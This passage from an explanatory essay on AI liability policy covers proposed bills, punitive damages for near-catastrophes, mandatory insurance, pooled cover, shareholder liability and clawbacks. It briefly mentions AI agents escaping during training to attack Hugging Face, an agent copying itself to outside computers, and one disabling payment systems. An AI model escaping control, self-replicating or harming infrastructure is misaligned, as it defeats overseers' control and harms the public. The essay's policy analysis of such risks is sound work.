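| AI Agent Accountability Act | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking it had reason to expect | Announced October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Its product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, or it failed to warn | Introduced September 2025 |
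| New Jersey A5607 | Its chatbot injured a user | In committee |
| Future of Life Institute model law | Its frontier model caused a catastrophe | Text for states to adopt |

Two of these texts would make it harder for a developer to pass its losses on to others. The AI LEAD Act would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains. If the developer were insolvent, the business that used its model might have to pay instead, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would give large customers a reason to check a developer's finances as well as its model. The Future of Life Institute text would cancel contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's costs, and would give victims six years to sue after discovering the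 injury.

None of these proposals is law. Even if they were, most victims could in practice collect no more than the company is worth, so the proposals would do little about the largest harms.

### Charging for the catastrophe that was avoided

Weil's central idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is that if a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, a court could charge it more for smaller accidents that come from the same danger. The court would do this through punitive damages, which are added to a victim's compensation and normally punish outrageous conduct. Weil would also use them to collect the expected cost of the catastrophe.

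Suppose a release has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion incident, such as an AI agent disabling a city's payment systems. The same fault has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $10,000 billion in harm. There is therefore one catastrophe for every 1,000 incidents on average, and the extra charge for each incident is

$10,000 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

The company would pay $11 billion after an incident, which it can afford. The charge greatly changes its expected loss when it is deciding on the release.

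| | Expected cost to the public | Expected cost to the owners now | With the extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Catastrophe | $1,000m | $150m | $150m |
| Extra charge | – | – | $1,000m |
| Total | $1,100m | $250m | $1,250m |

A $600 million safety measure that removed the fault would be worth the money to the public. The owners would refuse to buy it now, because it would save them only $250 million, but they would buy it if they had to pay the charge.

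The $10 billion is slightly too high, because the owners would also lose their $1,500 billion company in a catastrophe. To make the owners' expected cost equal the public's, a court would count only the other $8,500 billion and charge $8.5 billion per incident.

The calculation depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000 chance, for which nobody has data. At 1 in 100 the charge would be $100 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be $100 million. Public estimates of the danger from AI are too broad to supply the number. Amodei has said there is a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That estimate covers every developer and every kind of disaster, so a jury could not use it to work out how close one agent came to causing a disaster. Informed people also disagree widely about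 the broader risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records gave 0.38 per cent. A jury persuaded by the experts might set a charge about eight times as high as one persuaded by the forecasters.

Weil's supporters can answer that courts already set the figure at zero, and that this is almost certainly too low. A legislature could also replace the jury's guess with a published schedule, under which developers would owe far more for an agent that copied itself to outside computers than for a chatbot that gave bad legal advice. The amounts would still be guesses, but developers would know them in advance.

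The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards would be lawful at ten or more times the victim's compensation, and the charge here is ten times. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A statutory charge paid into a public fund might avoid these limits, though companies would challenge it.

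Developers might also respond by preventing the incidents without reducing the larger danger. A company could train its agents to avoid the kind of attack that leads to lawsuits, while leaving whatever made them dangerous in place. Weil acknowledges this problem in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making the charge depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together. The charge would be high if halving the chance of a given accident also halved the chance of catastrophe, and low if the chance of catastrophe hardly changed. This is the right principle, but it requires the court to estimate how closely the risks are linked, which is a second unknown.

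### Insurance as a condition of release

A law could require developers to insure against harm to others before they release a model. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the model, and the developer would pay for the risk up front. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, full cover would cost at least $10 billion. Testing that halved the risk would save $5 billion in premiums, so a developer would gain by spending $2 billion on it. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil's current proposal includes this requirement and calls for more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

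Insurers have so far offered only small amounts of cover for AI and have started to exclude it from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have covered businesses against chatbots that perform badly, and the reinsurer Munich Re has offered similar cover since 2018. These policies mostly cover everyday errors, whose frequency insurers can measure.

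The lawyers Keith heard doubted that insurers could price larger risks. The technology changes faster than insurers can gather claims data, and different companies' systems may share a weakness. A home insurer can expect most houses not to burn in the same year, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses in a day.

Requiring developers to carry a modest amount of insurance could still help. An insurer that must pay the first $5 billion of losses has a strong reason to send engineers to inspect, even if nobody will sell cover for $1 trillion. If no insurer would cover a model at a reasonable price, a developer that says the model is safe would have to explain why. The developer should still bear part of every loss, because full cover would bring back the carelessness that fire insurers feared.

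### Pooled cover on the nuclear model

The nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each large US reactor must now buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly $16 billion. The law also limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any damage above it.

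A pool gives each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. Suppose five AI developers each had to contribute up to $100 billion after a disaster at any of them. If one had a 2 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, each of the others would face an expected loss of up to $2 billion. An inspection scheme that halved that chance would save each of them up to $1 billion, giving them good reason to support inspections and share warnings.

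But a careful developer may object to paying for a careless one, and a cap on liability subsidizes any activity dangerous enough to cause harm above the cap. Price-Anderson's $16 billion would cover less than 0.2 per cent of the harm in the hypothetical case. Lawmakers could answer both complaints by charging riskier developers more and making the company at fault liable for all harm beyond what the pool covers. They could not, however, spread the risk as widely as the nuclear industry does. Nearly a hundred reactors share the cost of one accident, while five developers would have only $500 billion between them, and the disaster might also destroy much of their value.

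### Shareholders who owe more than their shares

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, 1991) proposed that if a company could not pay the people it had injured, each shareholder would owe a share of the shortfall proportional to their holdings. Lenders and suppliers, who can bargain with the company in advance, would have no such claim on shareholders.

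In the invented case, the shortfall would be $8,500 billion. A founder with 2 per cent of the company would lose a $30 billion stake and owe another $170 billion, which the founder almost certainly could not pay. A saver who had put $1,000 into the shares would lose that money and owe another $5,667.

A milder rule would copy the double liability of the old American banks, whose shareholders took fewer risks under it. If the invented company's owners could lose another $1,500 billion, a 1 per cent chance of disaster would cost them $30 billion on average instead of $15 billion. That would equal their gain from the release, so they would hold back if the risk were any higher.

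The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that investors would get round the rule. He expected shares to move to people whom US courts could not reach or who had no assets to seize, while richer investors bought contracts that tracked the share price without making them shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman thought lawmakers could control most of this. They also suggested fixing the list of liable shareholders no later than when managers learned that claims were very likely, so that insiders could not escape liability by then selling their shares.

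Large AI investors would find it harder to hide than the scattered owners of an ordinary company. Amazon and Google are publicly known to hold billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic shares, and both have a great deal to lose. However, dividing liability in proportion to shares does not match it to control. The Anthropic founders' special voting share has no claim on profits and might carry no liability either. Legislators could limit the extra liability to holders with large stakes or special voting rights, which would also spare a saver with $1,000 invested.

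### Pay that the company can take back

A company can hold back part of an employee's pay for several years and cancel it if the employee's decisions turn out badly. It can also reclaim money it has already paid, which is called a clawback. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require listed companies to recover some executive bonuses after correcting serious errors in their accounts. That rule protects investors who relied on false figures, but does not cover harm that an AI model causes to third parties.

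Suppose a manager would earn a $50,000 bonus for meeting a release date, but could meet it only by skipping tests, which would add a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident. If an accident would cost the manager $2 million in deferred pay, the expected loss from skipping the tests would be $100,000, and the manager would run them.

The numbers are very different for a founder. Each of Anthropic's founders sold $280 million of shares at the listing. If the company had locked that money away and could take it after a disaster, a 1 per cent risk of disaster would cost each founder $2.8 million on average. A founder with 2 per cent of the invented company would expect to gain $300 million from the release, so the threat of losing the locked-up money would make almost no difference.

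Deferred pay can also do harm. If its value rises with the share price, it gives executives a large stake in their company, and such stakes failed to protect the banks in 2008. An employee who will lose money when an accident becomes public has a reason to hide it. OpenAI's exit agreements showed how strongly the threat of losing equity can discourage people from speaking. A better contract would make employees forfeit pay for harm to outsiders, let an independent person decide when that happens, and protect the pay of anyone who reports a danger promptly. Even then, most deferral periods end within a decade, while DuPont's penalty took 33 years.

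### Harms that need rules before release

Payment after the fact cannot work if a disaster destroys the companies and insurers that would pay, or leaves nobody to claim. Charging more for small accidents can help only if they happen before a large one. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter a large disaster that comes without such warning, and is not sure that any politically realistic policy would. Liability also fails when victims cannot trace the harm to a developer. Keith's panellists said the same of threats to national security and critical infrastructure, where the damage extends well beyond the people who could sue.

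Even if owners had to pay for all the harm they caused, the developer would still be the one estimating the risk. Suppose the owners in the invented case somehow had to pay all $10,000 billion, but believed that the release added a 0.01 per cent risk instead of the true 1 per cent. They would expect to lose $1 billion and gain $30 billion, so they would release the model. A larger penalty would not correct their mistake unless it led them to investigate. Someone outside the company therefore has to be able to examine the model and stop the release.

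Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside developers to test models before internal use or public release, and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed too dangerous. Testing before internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during training. The bill's sponsors also want emergency powers to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

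Safety rules can also be too strict. In Tsoy's model of everyday AI errors, a minimum standard makes companies spend more on safety, but a very strict one can reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market. That could be the right result for an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, but losing a travel agency's chatbot would mostly deprive people of something useful, and ordinary liability would probably be enough in that case.

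Under the plan Amodei published on 30 November, a developer that complied with the new rules would remain liable for the harm it caused, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Developers often ask instead for protection from lawsuits in return for following safety rules. Remaining liable would still give a developer a financial reason to fix a fault it knew of but its examiners had missed.
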